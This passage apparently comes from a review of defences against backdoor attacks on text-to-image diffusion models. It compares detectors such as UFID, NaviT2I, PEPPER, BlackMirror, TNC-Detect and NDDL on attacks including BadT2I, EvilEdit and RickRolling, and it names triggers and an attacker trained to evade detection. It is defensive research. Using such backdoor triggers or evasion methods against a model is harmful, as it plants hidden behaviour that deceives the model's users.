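| TNC-Detect | 96.2% | 93.8% | 91.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% |

UFID did almost as well as NaviT2I on VillanDiffusion, but testing only that attack would have hidden how much they differ on others. On BadT2I's one-token trigger, UFID did no better than guessing, while NaviT2I was right 91% of the time. NaviT2I was close to guessing on DreamBooth. According to the paper, this is because DreamBooth's backdoor mostly disturbs the middle and later denoising steps, while NaviT2I checks the first.

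A defence paper therefore needs to test its defence against at least one attack for each target type it claims to cover, and preferably several that alter different parts of the model. Averaging results across attacks doesn't remove this need, because adding more fixed-picture attacks to the test would raise UFID's average without improving UFID.

The EvilEdit scores may also be low because the attack often failed. In the paper's repair experiments, EvilEdit's success rate before any repair was 46.8%. On a test with equal numbers of triggered and clean captions, a detector that flagged exactly the triggered captions that produced the target would have an accuracy of (46.8% + 100%)/2, or 73.4%. TNC-Detect scored 74.4%, so the captions it missed may mostly have been ones on which the backdoor did nothing, which would hardly matter to a user.

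### Recent defences and what they need

Recent defences differ in how much access they need. PEPPER needs only the caption. It uses a language model to replace phrases with ones that differ in meaning but would look similar in a picture, such as "beige beverage" for "latte coffee". It also adds small details, because some triggers work less well in long captions.

Chew and colleagues tested PEPPER on nine triggers from four attacks, using long captions. The attacks' average success rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was about 10% with PEPPER, 14% with UFID and 32% with T2IShield. PEPPER stopped both RickRolling triggers completely, while UFID left them with success rates of 28% and 38%. UFID did better on the "latte coffee" trigger, which had a success rate of 0% with UFID and 73% with PEPPER. The two EvilEdit triggers don't help compare the defences, because EvilEdit failed on long captions even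 without a defence.

Combining PEPPER with UFID cut the average to about 0.4%. This comparison leaves out UFID's false alarms, and UFID flagged about half of clean captions in the tests by Li and colleagues. PEPPER also has a drawback, since it rewrites everyone's captions. Its FID (lower is better) was 32 to 43, compared with 23 to 38 for T2IShield. PEPPER gave about as much protection with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as with GPT-4.1, which the main tests used.

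BlackMirror needs the caption and the generated images. To check whether an unexpected or missing object comes from a backdoor, it removes correctly drawn objects from the caption and generates five new images. This should change the scene while keeping the trigger. For an unexpected object o, the score is

s(o) = (1/N) · Σᵢ pᵢ(o)

where pᵢ(o) is the probability that a vision-language model assigns to "yes" when asked whether image i contains o, and N is the number of images. For a missing object it uses 1 − pᵢ(o). BlackMirror flags the caption if the highest score exceeds 0.999, and it checks for patches and unexpected styles separately.

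The defence caught at least 86% of triggered captions for every target type in the main test. False alarm rates ranged from 0% for PaaS to 28% for VillanDiffusion and BadT2I's style backdoor. Li and colleagues chose the threshold using results on these attacks, which could have made the figures too favourable. But the averages were similar on a second set of targets, with 90% of triggered captions caught and a false alarm rate of 11%.

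The second set also exposed a weakness that a test with dogs and cats would not reveal. When BadT2I turned motorbikes into bikes, BlackMirror caught only 52% of attacks. It compares objects under instructions to treat two descriptions as the same if one is a subset or typical example of the other, so the language model may have accepted a bike as a motorbike.

TNC-Detect, from *Backdoor Sentinel*, needs the denoiser's noise estimates but not its weights. At each step it computes the mean squared difference between the current estimate and the adjacent one. It flags a caption if any difference in the monitored steps exceeds

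τₜ = μₜ + kₜ · σₜ

where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation at step t for 500 clean captions. The multiplier kₜ varies between 2.5 and 6, and is larger at steps where clean captions vary less. The baseline has to use the same guidance setting as the user, because a different setting changes the noise estimates and sharply reduces accuracy.

The paper also tests an attacker who trains the backdoor to avoid this detector. Detection became less accurate, but image quality also fell considerably, with or without the trigger.

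Its repair method starts from one flagged caption, which a language model expands into 100 longer ones. A clean model generates reference images for these captions. The repair then trains the backdoored model for 50 steps, only on the part of denoising where the detector found anomalies. This takes about three minutes on one A100 data-centre graphics processor.

| Attack | ASR before and after | FID on clean captions, before and after |
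|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 100% / 0% | 39.27 / 43.52 |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 100% / 0% | 41.19 / 46.62 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% / 4% | 36.28 / 44.36 |
| DreamBooth | 92.9% / 2% | 54.80 / 35.11 |

Average FID improved slightly, from 42.89 to 42.40, but only because DreamBooth had damaged its model so badly. For the other three attacks, FID got worse by four to eight points. The clean reference model was Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same model that the attacks had altered. A user who has that model could just use it, so the harder case is a customised model with no clean copy.

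NDDL, the method in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, needs full access to the model. It reduces each denoising step to measurements of the attention maps, the half-finished image and the noise estimate. A small network learns from clean captions to predict the next step's measurements from the current ones. For a new caption, the error at step t is

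Eₜ = (1/d) · ‖rₜ₊₁ − r̂ₜ₊₁‖²

where r is the actual list of measurements, r̂ the prediction and d the length of the list. NDDL averages the error over short windows of steps and flags the caption if the worst window exceeds a threshold set on clean captions.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its accuracy ranged from 96.8% to 99% across five attacks, including RickRolling, EvilEdit and the backdoored LoRA adapter of Lyu and colleagues. Against BadT2I, accuracy was 63.5% with attention measurements alone, 58.7% with noise measurements alone and 99% with all three types of measurement. Defences commonly require full access, including *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026), which detects triggered captions by scaling cross-attention and also needs a small set of clean reference inputs.

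The evidence on when BadT2I can be detected during denoising is inconsistent. *Backdoor Sentinel* found anomalies early enough to limit its repair to the first 20% of denoising. NDDL did worst on the first 15 of 50 steps and best on the middle steps. The two methods measure different things, so both results could be right, but neither supports a general rule about which steps to check.

### Newer models

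TNC-Detect became less accurate on newer models. Averaged over BadT2I's two triggers, its accuracy was 93% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 90% on SDXL and 81% on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. For the last model, it had to use differences between successive half-finished images instead of noise estimates. NaviT2I scored 51% on the same model, no better than chance.

NDDL reached 91.2% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 83.8% for NaviT2I and 42.2% for UFID. This test used only RickRolling, which alters the text encoder, so it isn't evidence of whether NDDL would detect a backdoor in the new transformer denoiser. It also isn't evidence that NaviT2I works better on version 3.5 than on version 3, because the two versions were tested with different attacks.

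### Why the papers do not add up to a ranking

Three of these papers tested some of the same detectors on EvilEdit. The table gives accuracy, except for Li and colleagues, where it gives the average of the true positive rate and the share of clean captions correctly passed. The two measures are equal when a test has equal numbers of triggered and clean captions.

| Paper | T2IShield | UFID | NaviT2I | The paper's own detector |
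|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 35% | 64% | 72% | 88% |
| *Backdoor Sentinel* | 49% to 51% | 54% | 63% | 74% |
| *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* | 85% | 63% | 95% | 99% |

T2IShield is worse than guessing in one paper and right 85% of the time in another, although both used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the trigger "beautiful cat". It ranks below UFID in two of the three papers and well above it in the third. NDDL's 99% and TNC-Detect's 74% are not directly comparable, because they come from tests whose results for the same older detectors differ by more than 30 points. NaviT2I beats both UFID and T2IShield in all three papers, so that part of the ranking is reasonably secure for EvilEdit.

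The captions are one likely cause. Li and colleagues used a language model to write captions in the style of Flickr photographs, *Backdoor Sentinel* used MS-COCO, and the NDDL experiments used DiffusionDB. EvilEdit is sensitive to the wording around its trigger, so it may have worked much more often on some of these captions than on others.

The papers also appear to differ on what a detector should catch. Li and colleagues count a triggered caption as an attack only if the image shows the target, and as benign if it doesn't. The NDDL tests divide captions by whether they contain the trigger. A detector that doesn't flag captions whose triggers fail would do well under Li and colleagues' rule but badly in the NDDL tests.

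Small samples also add uncertainty. Li and colleagues describe 200 captions for each pair of original and target, but their percentages fit a test of about 50. For example, BlackMirror's results on EvilEdit are consistent with catching 18 of 21 attacks and raising 3 false alarms on 29 benign images. Most of T2IShield's rates in the same table fit 35 triggered captions and 15 clean ones, so the table may not compare detectors on the same test set. With 15 clean captions, a single false alarm changes the false positive rate by almost seven percentage points.

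A shared test could use the backdoored models from BackdoorDM, with one set of captions and at least one attack per target type. The evaluator would set each detector's threshold using only clean captions, so that it refuses, say, 5% of them. The evaluator would then report the share of triggered captions each detector catches, separately for those that produced the target and those that didn't.
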